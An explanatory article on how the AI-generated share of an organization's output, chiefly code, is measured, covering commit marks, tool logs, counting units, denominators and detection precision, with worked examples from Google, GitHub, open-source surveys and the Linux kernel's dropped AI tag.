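# Measuring how much of an organization's output is AI-generated

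## What counts as AI-generated output

The AI share of an organization's output is the fraction of a stated body of work, such as program code, documents or replies to customers, that AI systems generated. Companies and AI laboratories publish such figures, mostly for code. Others use them to judge how fast AI is taking over software work, how much of that work humans still check, and whether AI-generated code has more security flaws. A finished file rarely shows whether AI generated it, because a language model and a person can write identical lines of code. Measurement therefore depends on indirect evidence: labels that programmers attach to their changes, logs that AI tools keep, surveys of staff, programs that classify text by its content, and close investigation of random samples.

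Each of these methods requires deciding first what to count. Two careful measurements of the same company can differ by tens of percentage points because one counts lines of code and the other counts batches of changes, or because only one includes throwaway scripts. Knowing how code gets from a programmer's screen into a product helps explain these differences.

### From edit to merged code

Programmers keep shared code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores every recorded change with its date and author's name. The code and its history make up a repository, and many organizations host theirs on the service GitHub.

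Git records edits to files only when the programmer, or an AI tool acting for the programmer, saves them as a commit, which is a set of changes with a short message. It keeps nothing of what happened between commits. If a person types a line, deletes it and has an AI tool write it again before the next commit, Git records only the AI tool's version.

When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared codebase. Reviewers can then see the discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests and the changed lines, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. Colleagues comment, the programmer adds further commits in response, and someone with permission merges the result. The code that reaches users has normally been merged. Much code never is, including abandoned pull requests, experiments and scripts that someone runs only once.

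Merging a pull request can erase evidence of which commits were AI-generated. GitHub's default method preserves every commit, but many teams prefer to "squash" them into one. GitHub's *Pull request merges* recommends squashing for pull requests with many small fix-up commits, but GitHub's guide to merge methods lists a disadvantage: the team loses the record of who authored the squashed commits. If a pull request has nine commits by a person and one by an AI tool, squashing leaves a single commit. Whether that commit mentions AI depends on the repository's settings and on whether the person merging edits the message. A researcher who finds the mention has to count the whole commit as AI-assisted or exclude it.

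### Unit, degree and denominator

The measured share of AI-generated output depends on the unit counted. Possible units include characters, lines, functions (named blocks of code that do one job), commits, pull requests and whole documents. Larger units tend to raise the share when any AI contribution is enough for a unit to count. In the analytics for Claude Code, the coding tool of the AI company Anthropic, a pull request counts as AI-assisted if it contains at least one line written with the tool. Tools also differ in which lines they count. Anthropic counts only "effective lines", which exclude empty lines, lines with only brackets, and lines of three characters or fewer. A rival dashboard from the software company JetBrains, described in *AI activity and impact*, includes deleted lines as well as new ones in its total of what an AI agent has generated.

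The AI-generated share of a project's output will usually be lower when measured in commits than in lines, because AI-assisted commits tend to be larger. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop with tools until a task is done. Among projects that used such agents, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit and 4 for the median commit by an ordinary bot, such as one that updates version numbers.

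Anyone measuring AI-generated output also chooses how much AI involvement to require. Output is AI-assisted if an AI tool contributed to it at all, and AI-authored if the AI wrote the final content, apart from minor human edits. Everything AI-authored is also AI-assisted, so the AI-assisted share is always at least as large as the AI-authored share.

Research on prose makes finer distinctions. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four levels: purely human text, human text with surface polish from a model, human material that a model has reorganized, and text that a model wrote from little more than a topic. They assigned each text a level according to how they had produced it, because the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process and a detector's score does not measure it directly.

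AI involvement can instead be measured on a sliding scale. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines the magnitude of AI editing as S = Q × M, where Q is the proportion of words that AI editing affected and M is the average strength of the change to those words, from 0 to 1. Two texts that most people would describe quite differently can get the same score. A text in which AI lightly altered 80% of the words (M = 0.25) gets S = 0.2, and so does one in which it replaced a quarter of the words almost entirely (M = 0.8).

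Converting a scale into a share still requires a cut-off. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports results from EditLens, a program that scores how heavily AI has edited a text, in three zones: human below 0.16, edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above 0.63. The same documents can therefore produce different shares, depending on where the thresholds are set.

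The AI-generated share also depends on the denominator, the total output against which AI output is measured. The total can include everything that people and tools produced or only what the organization merged. It can also include or exclude files that conventional software generates, such as build output and lock files (lists of the exact versions of outside packages that a project uses). Anthropic's customer dashboard excludes these files. JetBrains divides committed AI lines by the sum of committed AI and human lines, a formula that has no separate category for lines generated by conventional software.

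Whether pasted text is counted can greatly change the measured share of AI output, as it did at Google. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports on code completion, a feature that suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types. Over four weeks in March 2025, the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions made up 28.7% of all accepted, typed and pasted characters. When pasted characters were left out of the total, the share was 70.6%. Together the two percentages imply that, of every 100 characters, about 29 came from the AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Either figure is defensible, because much pasting only moves existing code around but some of it brings in new material.

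### One invented month

Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month. AI wrote 60,000 of them, people wrote 30,000, and build tools generated 10,000. Staff also produced 100,000 lines of scripts that they never merged, and AI wrote 95,000 of those. The merged code was split across 1,000 commits, 400 of which involved AI.

| Body of output | AI part | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
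| Merged lines | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines without build-tool output | 60,000 | 90,000 | 67% |
| Merged lines plus unmerged scripts | 155,000 | 200,000 | 77.5% |
| Commits | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |

The company could accurately publish either 40% or 77.5%. The second figure is higher because it includes scripts that never reached a customer. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80% for lines merged to production and 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

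Commit size explains why the 40% looks out of line with the rest. If all the AI's lines were in the 400 commits and all the human lines were in the other 600, the AI commits would average 150 lines and the human ones 50. That three-to-one ratio is close to the ratio of the medians that Robbes and colleagues found on GitHub.

Pull requests and squashing widen the range further. Suppose the 1,000 commits come in 200 pull requests of five commits each. The 400 commits with AI involvement could fill 80 pull requests or be spread two apiece across all 200. If one AI-generated line is enough for a pull request to count, the AI share of pull requests could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If a team squashes each pull request into one commit, the AI share of commits has the same range.

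The measured share also depends on how much AI involvement counts. If AI tools had polished half of the 30,000 human-written lines before the merge, the AI-authored share of merged lines would still be 60%, but the AI-assisted share would rise to 75%.

### Hard cases

Some work is hard to classify however carefully an organization words its rules. Suppose an AI tool drafts ten lines of code and a programmer then changes about a third of each line. Anthropic's dashboard does not attribute code to the AI once developers have altered it by more than 20%, so it would not count these lines as AI-generated. *Agent Trace*, a draft standard that the code-editor company Cursor published in January 2026, labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and these would be mixed. By the definitions above, they are AI-assisted but no longer AI-authored. None of these answers is wrong, though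 a fixed cut-off means that raising the change from 19% to 21% removes all of the AI's credit.

A person might instead write 200 lines and ask an AI tool to tidy the names and spacing. If the tool changes every line, a count of changed lines would credit it with all 200, even though the design and logic are the person's. These lines are only AI-assisted, but Cursor's scheme gives them the same "mixed" label as the reworked AI draft. Git's records don't help much either. The "git blame" command finds the last change to a line but doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made it, as the consultancy Thoughtworks noted in *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment of Cursor's proposal.

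Whether a person or an AI first wrote a text can matter for the writer, because academic policies often allow AI polish without disclosure but forbid students to disguise AI text as their own. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a text's creator from its editor, and gives some evidence that the creator's influence remains detectable after editing. Li, Sheng and colleagues counted how often each text used relations such as elaboration, contrast and cause, then compared the profiles. AI text that had gone through "humanizing" edits stayed closer to the AI original (average similarity 0.95) than to the human-written version (0.86). However, the paired human and AI versions already scored 0.84 against each other, so the scores span a narrow range and would be a weak basis for a verdict on one essay. Ordinary detectors that offer only "human" or "AI" do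 worse still. *SnapJudge* (2026) adds a separate class for AI-polished text because some conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model.

Dictation is harder to classify. If a programmer with an injured wrist speaks every line and an AI tool enters it, a log of insertions would put the AI share at 100%. But the tool has contributed almost nothing to the content, so "AI-assisted" is the sensible label. Instructions range from exact wording to a vague wish, with no obvious point at which the person stops being the author. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) addresses the same problem for essays, where a student includes their own ideas and phrases in the prompt. It proposes a system that estimates how much of the finished text came from the student.

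Text copied from a chat window is hard to count in practice. When a programmer pastes a chatbot's function into a file, the function is AI-authored, but the paste looks like any other. Google's formula puts short pastes in the denominator whatever their source, so a short function copied this way would lower the measured AI share. According to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics*, the logs for GitHub's coding assistant count a click on the Copy button as accepting the code, but not the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+C.

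It is sometimes unclear whether AI or a conventional tool produced the output. For example, an agent may write a script that generates 5,000 lines. Cursor's draft standard attributes those lines to the agent, but a rule that excludes generated files could remove them from the count.

### Why most of the evidence comes from software

Software development leaves a record that few other kinds of work do. Git stores the content, date and stated author of each commit, millions of repositories are public, and coding agents often sign their commits or leave configuration files. These records allowed Robbes and colleagues to survey a large number of projects, but they note that older completion tools, which work inside the editor, leave no explicit trace in the repository.

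A report or press release usually reaches its readers as a single finished file. In prose, the nearest equivalents to a line of code are the word, the sentence and the passage, and the equivalent of a pull request is the document. Publication is the equivalent of merging, so an organization has to decide whether to count internal drafts and notes. It also has to decide how to treat boilerplate, such as a standard legal notice, just as it does with build-tool output.

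In customer service, the small unit is the message and the large unit is the conversation, or the case if a customer writes several times about one problem. A reply would be AI-authored if the AI sent it itself, and AI-assisted if a human agent edited the AI's suggestion before sending it. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, AI handles 500 alone, starts 200 that it passes to a person, and plays no part in 300. The AI share is 50% if only conversations without a human count, and 70% if any AI involvement counts. Measured by messages, the share could be lower than either figure, since the easy conversations that AI finishes alone are likely to be short. If a company's customers mostly telephone, a share with chat conversations as its denominator leaves out most of the company's customer service.

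### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Even after the definitions are set, a method misclassifies some items. Recall is the fraction of AI-generated items that the method detects. The false positive rate is the fraction of human-made items that it marks as AI-generated. Precision is the fraction of marked items that are AI-generated.

Precision depends on how common AI-generated items are, even when the method itself stays the same. Take 2,000 items and a method with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

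| | 600 AI items, 1,400 human | 100 AI items, 1,900 human |
|---|---|---|
| AI items marked | 540 | 90 |
| AI items missed | 60 | 10 |
| Human items wrongly marked | 70 | 95 |
| Human items left unmarked | 1,330 | 1,805 |
| All marked items | 610 | 185 |
| Precision | 540 / 610, about 89% | 90 / 185, about 49% |

With 100 AI items, a person whose work the method marks is slightly more likely than not to have written it without AI. The general formula, for a true AI share p, recall r and false positive rate f, is

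precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Precision is one half when the true share of AI-generated work is f / (r + f), where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Here that share is about 5.3%. When the true share is smaller, most of the work marked as AI-generated is marked wrongly.

Manually checking the items marked as AI-generated gives an estimate of precision but not of recall, because the missed items are unmarked and mixed in with the human ones. This is the main problem with counting only declared AI use. People seldom label work they did themselves as an AI's, so precision is high, but every undeclared use lowers recall, and the declarations don't show by how much. Such a count therefore gives a lower bound on the true share.

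## Declared marks in version control

The simplest way to estimate how much code AI generates is to count the marks that AI tools leave in version control. Anyone can do this for any public repository without seeing a company's internal logs or judging the code itself. The amount of AI use that the count misses depends on the tool, the project and where the researcher looks.

### Four kinds of trace

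*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched for traces of AI tools in World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories. It used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and sorted the traces into four types.

Some tools commit from their own accounts. By December 2024, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had made 7,972 commits under a single name and email address. Such a commit is strong evidence that the tool produced the content, although a person may have dictated the change or corrected it before it was committed. Git doesn't verify identities, so in principle anyone could commit under the tool's name and address.

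Other tools add text to the commit message. The coding platform Replit adds "Generated by Replit", a phrase that appeared in 385,668 commits in the December 2024 snapshot. Claude Code adds the trailer `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. This text shows that the tool had some part in the commit, which could be as small as writing the message.

Aider, a terminal tool, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name in the author field. Khosravani and Mockus found 355 developers with that suffix and 25,215 commits by them, but only four Aider configuration files in the whole archive. The suffix identifies the developer and the tool, but not how the work was divided between them. Searching by name can also match the wrong people, as when one pattern meant for Claude matched human authors called Claude. None of eight sampled commits was correctly matched in one snapshot, and four of eight were in another.

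Finally, a project may contain a configuration file for an AI tool while its commits have no mark. In December 2024, 92,276 projects had a file of instructions for GitHub Copilot, yet Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Cursor's rules file appeared in 28,909 projects, but the search found no Cursor commits. A configuration file proves that someone prepared the project for the tool, but not that anyone used it or that AI wrote any particular commit.

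### How reliable the marks are

The number of Claude Code commits found depends heavily on which traces a researcher searches for. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits from its bot account and about 822,000 more by searching commit messages, for a total of 850,157. A researcher who looked up only the bot account would have found 3.3% of that total and ranked Claude Code fifth among AI agents instead of second.

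Khosravani and Mockus estimated precision by hand-checking random samples of each type of trace. They report 495 labels, but the samples they list add up to 485. The table gives the share of correct matches, the 95% interval and the number of labels.

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% (96.0–100), 92 labels | 100% (96.0–100), 92 labels |
| Text in the commit message | 75.0% (64.5–83.2), 80 labels | 90.5% (83.0–94.9), 95 labels |
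| Suffix on the author's name | 78.9% (63.7–88.9), 38 labels | 86.8% (72.7–94.2), 38 labels |
| Genuine configuration file | no sample | 92.0% (81.2–96.8), 50 labels |

These are Wilson intervals, which account for sampling error in small samples. When all n sampled matches are correct, the lower limit is n / (n + 1.96²). For 92 out of 92, that is 92 / 95.84, or 96.0%, so the interval still allows for about one wrong match in 25.

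The labellers worked from the commit message and the project's address. They could judge whether a mark came from the tool, but they had no record of the editing. High precision here means that the marks are genuine, but people may still have written some of the code under them.

The 850,157 figure may also include false matches. Khosravani and Mockus call it a lower bound, which is right only if the commits they missed outnumber the false matches. Excluding Replit, message-text matching had a precision of 77.6% in that snapshot. If the same rate held for Claude Code alone, about 638,000 of the extra commits would be genuine and the total would be near 666,000. Bot-account lookup would then recover 4.2% of the total instead of 3.3%, still a small share. The pooled rate covers several tools and may be too low for Claude Code, which has a distinctive trailer.

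Absolute recall is unknown because nobody knows how many Claude Code commits left neither kind of mark. The overlap between two lists can help estimate how many commits both missed only when the lists are close to independent.

Recall also depends on the exact search pattern. Khosravani and Mockus's first pattern for Replit matched only four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, and only one of those matches was correct. When they added a trailer that also appeared in Replit's messages, beginning `Replit-Commit-Author:`, the count rose to 312,705. Without the hand check, they could have reported that Replit had almost disappeared.

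Khosravani and Mockus checked whether projects with configuration files also had marked commits. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 snapshot, 13,407 (63.6%) did. The share was similar among the GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used open-source packages, where 353 had instruction files for AI agents in July 2026 and 228 of these (65%) had at least one commit with a declared AI mark in the previous year. The remaining third may have used AI without leaving marks, or may have set up a tool and never used it.

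### Commits and pull requests show different tools

Researchers can also look for AI tools in pull requests. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents up to 1 August 2025, from 116,211 GitHub repositories and 72,189 developers. They identified the pull requests by the agents' bot accounts, labels attached by the agents' platforms, and commit metadata, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Another mark is the name of the branch, the separate line of work from which a programmer or agent opens a pull request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) selected repositories for three of the agents by branches whose names began with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`.

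Khosravani and Mockus set these pull requests beside their own commit counts from the October 2025 snapshot:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests and almost none of the commits, while Claude Code shows the reverse pattern. A pull request can contain many commits but always contains at least one, so Codex must have produced at least 814,522 commits. Some never reached the archive because nobody merged them, but the search missed nearly all the rest.

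Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor run in the cloud and submit their work as pull requests, which teams then squash into a single commit that no longer mentions the agent. Claude Code and Devin commit directly and sign what they commit.

The search pattern may also have contributed. An early pattern for Codex matched unrelated projects with "codex" in their names, so Khosravani and Mockus narrowed it to two phrases, "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli". Codex can also add a co-author trailer, and the example in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), a guide to that setting, contains neither phrase. The search may therefore have missed Codex commits beyond the 731 in the April 2026 snapshot.

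The two sets of repositories barely overlap either. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, and the commit search detected Codex in 37 of them. In the months that AIDev covers, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, and AIDev missed 79% of those. Only Devin, which both commits directly and opens pull requests, appeared widely in both sets, which had 3,657 Devin repositories in common.

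What a company concludes about how it uses an AI tool can also depend on whether it looks at pull requests or direct commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, among those whose titles or messages followed a common labelling convention.

### The choice of repositories

Estimates of the declared share for open-source software range from under 1% to about 5%, and most of the difference comes from which projects researchers pick. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, covered about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 across fifteen widely used projects. RedMonk counted a commit if its author was a known AI agent or a co-author trailer named an AI tool. Dozens of commits qualified, less than 1% of the total.

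RedMonk presents this as a minimum. It reports that its sample has five small, five medium and five large projects, and that it favoured projects written in C to make the different sizes comparable. Two projects supplied 73% of the marked commits, and almost half of the projects had none.

In a much larger set of 5,682 GitHub repositories, those behind the most-depended-on packages in sixteen package registries, a higher share of commits in the same six months had a declared mark (4.13%). That count also includes commits marked with `Assisted-By` trailers that name an AI tool or with attribution formats specific to particular tools. Applying both sets of signals to both sets of repositories separates the effect of the signals from the effect of the repositories. These figures leave out merge commits, which Git creates when it joins two lines of work.

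| Repositories | RedMonk's two signals | All four signals |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects (17,323 commits) | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| 5,682 critical repositories (308,354 commits) | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Changing the repositories raises the share by three percentage points in either column, compared with about half a point in either row for adding signals. The added signals still almost double the share for RedMonk's projects, where marks are rare, and their effect can be much larger in a single project. In go-git, a Git library, RedMonk's two signals detect 12 marked commits out of 731, while all four detect 269.

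Even in a large sample, a few repositories can account for so many of the marked commits that the average is a poor guide to a typical project. Over the year to July 2026, ten of the critical repositories supplied 41% of all marked commits, and the median repository had none. Packages for NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had the highest share of any large registry, at 6.84%, but removing six groups of mostly Microsoft repositories lowers it to 0.88%.

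In the same set, the share of commits with declared marks rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all the growth came from commits in which people declared that a tool had helped them, whose share rose from 0.08% to 4.92%. The share of commits by autonomous agents hardly changed, going from 0.40% to 0.41%.

Khosravani and Mockus report a similar rise, from 1.6% of commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. They include only projects with at least one AI-marked commit, so their percentages overstate the declared share for open source as a whole.

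### How marks disappear

Squash merging can remove a mark after a tool has written it, and user settings can stop the tool from writing one. In Claude Code, a single line in a settings file turns off the co-author trailer, according to a guide by VelvetShark. The setting affects only new commits, so AI use can appear to stop partway through a project's history when only the setting has changed.

Codex offers similar control. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* describes how a team can keep one profile that adds a trailer in automated pipelines and another that omits it during exploratory work. One engineer could therefore produce both marked and unmarked commits with the same tool. As of March 2026, company administrators could distribute a standard setting but could not stop engineers from overriding it.

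Default settings affect the declared share more than individual choices do, because most people don't change them. When a tool starts or stops signing its work, the declared share changes even if AI use doesn't. RedMonk notes that its data can't separate a rise in AI use from a rise in the number of tools that label their output. The same uncertainty applies to the growth in the critical repositories, where Claude Code trailers rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, while Copilot's went from one to two. A general change in disclosure habits would have affected both tools. New Claude models came out in February, so increased use is a plausible explanation, but the counts would also rise if Claude Code began signing a larger share of its commits.

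*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) analysed 14,300 GitHub commits whose messages mentioned any of eight AI tools or general terms such as "AI generated". Of these, 29.5% explicitly credited the AI with a contribution. The rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot, probably more because of automatic trailers than because of differences in users' honesty. These rates don't estimate recall, because the sample excluded commits whose messages didn't mention AI.

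Sometimes marks are missing altogether. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 student commits from three years of a prototyping course and found no AI co-author trailers in any year, so a count of trailers would have put the AI share of the course at zero. Students who acknowledged AI did so in ordinary prose, such as a sentence in the project's README file.

Contributors also have reasons to hide AI use. In Kraishan's data, commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though the tone stayed neutral. Some projects refuse AI contributions. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted them, but gives no count. Where AI is banned, a contributor who uses it anyway has a strong reason to delete the trailer, so a low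 declared share there is weak evidence of compliance.

### How a mark overstates

A trailer applies to a whole commit, however little the AI did. Suppose a programmer writes 400 lines, then asks an agent to fix a failing test and commit the result. The agent adds three lines and its usual trailer. It is correct to count this as one AI-assisted commit, but crediting the AI with all 403 lines overstates its contribution by a factor of more than 100. Squashing this commit with others increases the overcount if the trailer survives, because the trailer then applies to their lines too.

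Khosravani and Mockus tried to measure how often marks overstate the AI's part. They judged that 7 of 146 genuine marks in commit messages (4.8%) were on commits by a human author with the agent as co-author, and that the agent had produced the other commits. That suggests overstatement is uncommon, but their sample mixed several tools, and a labeller who reads only a commit message can't see how much a person rewrote. They advise treating such commits as "agent-touched". Measuring the AI's part requires finer records, such as the line-by-line records that the tool Git AI keeps.

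Conversely, a search that accepts every `Assisted-By` trailer would count human help as AI, because these trailers predate AI tools. Some in the critical repositories named people, including Daniel Stenberg.

### Why developers declare AI code, or don't

Developers can also declare AI use in a comment inside the code, which survives squashing because it is part of the file. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, collected 613 such declarations from 586 GitHub repositories by searching for phrases like "generated by GitHub Copilot" and "thanks ChatGPT". About 70% covered a specific part of a file, such as one function, and the rest covered the whole file. Some were detailed, including one that described a class as 75% human and 25% AI.

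Everything in that collection had a declaration, so it can't show how often developers leave one out. Kashif and colleagues surveyed 111 developers who use AI tools about this: 13.5% said they always declare AI-generated code, 63.1% sometimes and 23.4% never. Even if these answers are accurate and each developer generated the same amount of AI code, recall (the fraction of that code that is declared) could be anywhere from just over 13.5% to just under 76.6%, depending on how often "sometimes" is. The sample was also small and uneven, with 36% of respondents in Pakistan.

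The most common reason developers gave for declaring AI-generated code was to find it again for review or debugging (28 respondents), followed by transparency and ethics (23). Explaining why they didn't declare it, 13 respondents said they had changed the code so much that it had become their own. Another 13 thought a declaration unnecessary, and one compared it to declaring a spell-checker. A few mentioned laziness, the lack of any rule at work, or employers who discouraged declarations.

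These answers suggest that voluntary declarations miss some kinds of AI use more than others. Developers are more likely to label code they paste in unchanged than code they rework. Declared code is therefore a poor sample of AI-generated code in general, even when every label is accurate.

### Proposals for a standard mark

A common format would make marks easier to count. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes a set of headers at the end of each commit message. They name the tool and the model, summarize the task, and can include the prompts, the responses and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). An `AI-Role` header lists what the AI did, such as code generation, review or documentation. This would partly address the problem of using one label for every degree of AI help.

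The headers make commit messages longer. Spinellis's example, a request for a little more space below a title, takes ten lines of them. Recording prompts would also publish anything confidential in them. As an alternative, Spinellis suggests storing the headers as Git notes, which attach to a commit without changing its message. But Git doesn't download notes by default, so many counts would miss them. The figures for the critical repositories exclude notes for this reason.

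Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft from the foundation behind many open-source projects, addresses the objection that naming an AI as co-author in a commit trailer could look like a false legal claim. A US appeals court held in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that only a human can be an author. The draft tells contributors to name the human as author, but accepts `co-authored-by` for an AI as a record of where code came from. It also mentions a proposed `ai-assisted-by` tag that avoids the word "author". It leaves the choice to each project, so anyone counting AI-marked commits across Apache projects would still have to search for several formats.

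The Linux kernel had a standard mark and abandoned it. The project had asked contributors to name the tool and the model, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, where the last two words name conventional analysis tools. On the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026) recalled that this detail was meant to let developers find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model proved prone to a particular security flaw.

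In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) objected that the tags had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. Brauner added that most people outside the core contributors didn't disclose their AI use anyway. Brauner's patch shortened the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, and that wording went into the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. The change ended the advertising but removed the detail that both of Corbet's uses required.

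It also didn't specify how much AI help should require the tag. One participant in the discussion raised this question with a scale that began at patches an AI wrote in a single attempt. Another suggested adding a comment to each tag, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to writing everything for a person who understood none of it. Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let the maintainers of each part of the kernel set their own.

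Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the tag, in a patch that Pinchart (2026) quoted in a reply. Layton argued that compliance was inconsistent and that nobody had made clear what the data were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, disagreed in the same discussion, saying the tag was already useful for deciding how to review a patch. Another message pointed out that nobody can enforce the tag. A contributor can deny having used AI, and even a patch with many signs of AI use contains no definite proof.

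At a summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, Linux kernel maintainers dropped the requirement to tag AI-generated code, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported. By November, the kernel documentation no longer included the tag. The headline slightly overstates the change, because the maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a summit report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

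Reviewers can read a cover letter as easily as a tag, if contributors write one. But the letter is stored in a mailing-list archive, not in the commit message. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. The change also breaks the kernel's data series, because the number of marked commits is likely to fall after October 2026 even if developers use AI more.

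## Logs kept by AI tools

AI tools can record what they generate. Companies use these records, called tool logs or telemetry, to calculate AI's share of their code without asking programmers to label their commits. The logs capture even small contributions, such as an accepted half-line, that version control doesn't identify as AI-generated.

A log of insertions shows what a tool put into a programmer's editor, but much of that never reaches the finished product. Some systems still count everything the user accepted. Others compare the tool's past sessions with merged code, or label each line as the AI writes it and then track the label.

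### Counting accepted suggestions

Google has published its formula for code completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined it as

AI share = A / (A + T),

where A is the number of characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions and T is the number they typed. Pasted characters count in neither. The result was 50%, so programmers accepted as many characters as they typed.

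The AI share differs from the acceptance rate, which is the fraction of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Google's acceptance rate was 37% at the time, counting only suggestions that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds. A tool that makes only a few excellent suggestions a day could have a high acceptance rate and a tiny AI share.

Google later added pastes to the denominator. Tabachnyk and colleagues give the formula as A / (A + T + P), where P is the number of pasted characters, excluding full-file pastes and any paste of 1,000 characters or more. AI's share for March 2025 was 28.7% by this formula and 70.6% without pastes. Anyone who compared the 50% from 2024 with the 28.7% would conclude that AI's share had fallen by more than two-fifths, although it had risen by 20 percentage points by the older formula.

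EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure on 22 April 2026 for code that engineers then approved. It is Google's best-known figure, but Pichai gave neither a unit nor a denominator, and Google does not appear to have disclosed them since. Engineers may also have changed some of the code before approving it, and the figure does not show how much.

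Google's earlier figures give some hint of the method. *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) reports 25% for 2024 and 50% for fall 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives about 30% for April 2025.

| Date | AI share at Google | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% | Accepted and typed characters |
| 2024 | 25% | Not stated |
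| March 2025 | 70.6% | Accepted and typed characters |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Accepted, typed and pasted characters |
| April 2025 | About 30% | Not stated |
| Fall 2025 | 50% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | 75% | Not stated |

The unexplained figures for 2024 and April 2025 fit the formula with pastes much better than the one without. If Google still used that formula for its 75% figure in April 2026, typed and pasted characters together made up only 25% of the total, although pasted characters alone had made up 59% thirteen months earlier. Such a drop is possible because coding agents write whole files without pasting. But agents often edit files without offering a suggestion for the programmer to accept. If the 75% includes their work, Google probably extended or replaced its published formula.

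Google now seems unlikely to explain its percentage of AI-written code. In October 2026, Pichai said that the figure was no longer relevant at the company, which tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* describes its counts for Copilot as a "directional measure". Only editors and extensions above a minimum version report line counts, so a company's AI total can rise because its staff updated their software. The reports include each user's last known version, so an administrator can estimate how much is missing.

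Agents make the counts harder to interpret. In an example from GitHub, Copilot's chat panel showed 86 suggested lines, and the user copied or applied 5 lines. The agent also edited files directly, adding 2,342 lines and deleting 947. GitHub records these edits separately, with no suggested lines and no acceptances, because the user never had to accept them. A script that counted only the chat panel would find 5 added lines, while dividing all added lines by all suggested lines would give an acceptance rate of more than 2,700%.

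Software faults can also distort the logs. Copilot's command-line tool always reported zero suggested lines until GitHub corrected this in 2026, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports*. The tool could also count the same edit twice. Version 1.0.57 began reporting suggested lines and version 1.0.64 removed the duplicates, but GitHub warns of a possible slight undercount between the two. A company that installed both updates could see its figures change twice even if people worked the same way throughout.

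The metrics cover what Copilot suggested, added or deleted, so even if the line counts were exact, a company would still need a separate count of its total output to calculate the AI-generated share.

### From accepted lines to merged lines

Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from an engineering analytics vendor, warns against calculating that share by dividing accepted lines by merged lines, because an engineer could accept 200 AI-generated lines while creating a 10-line pull request.

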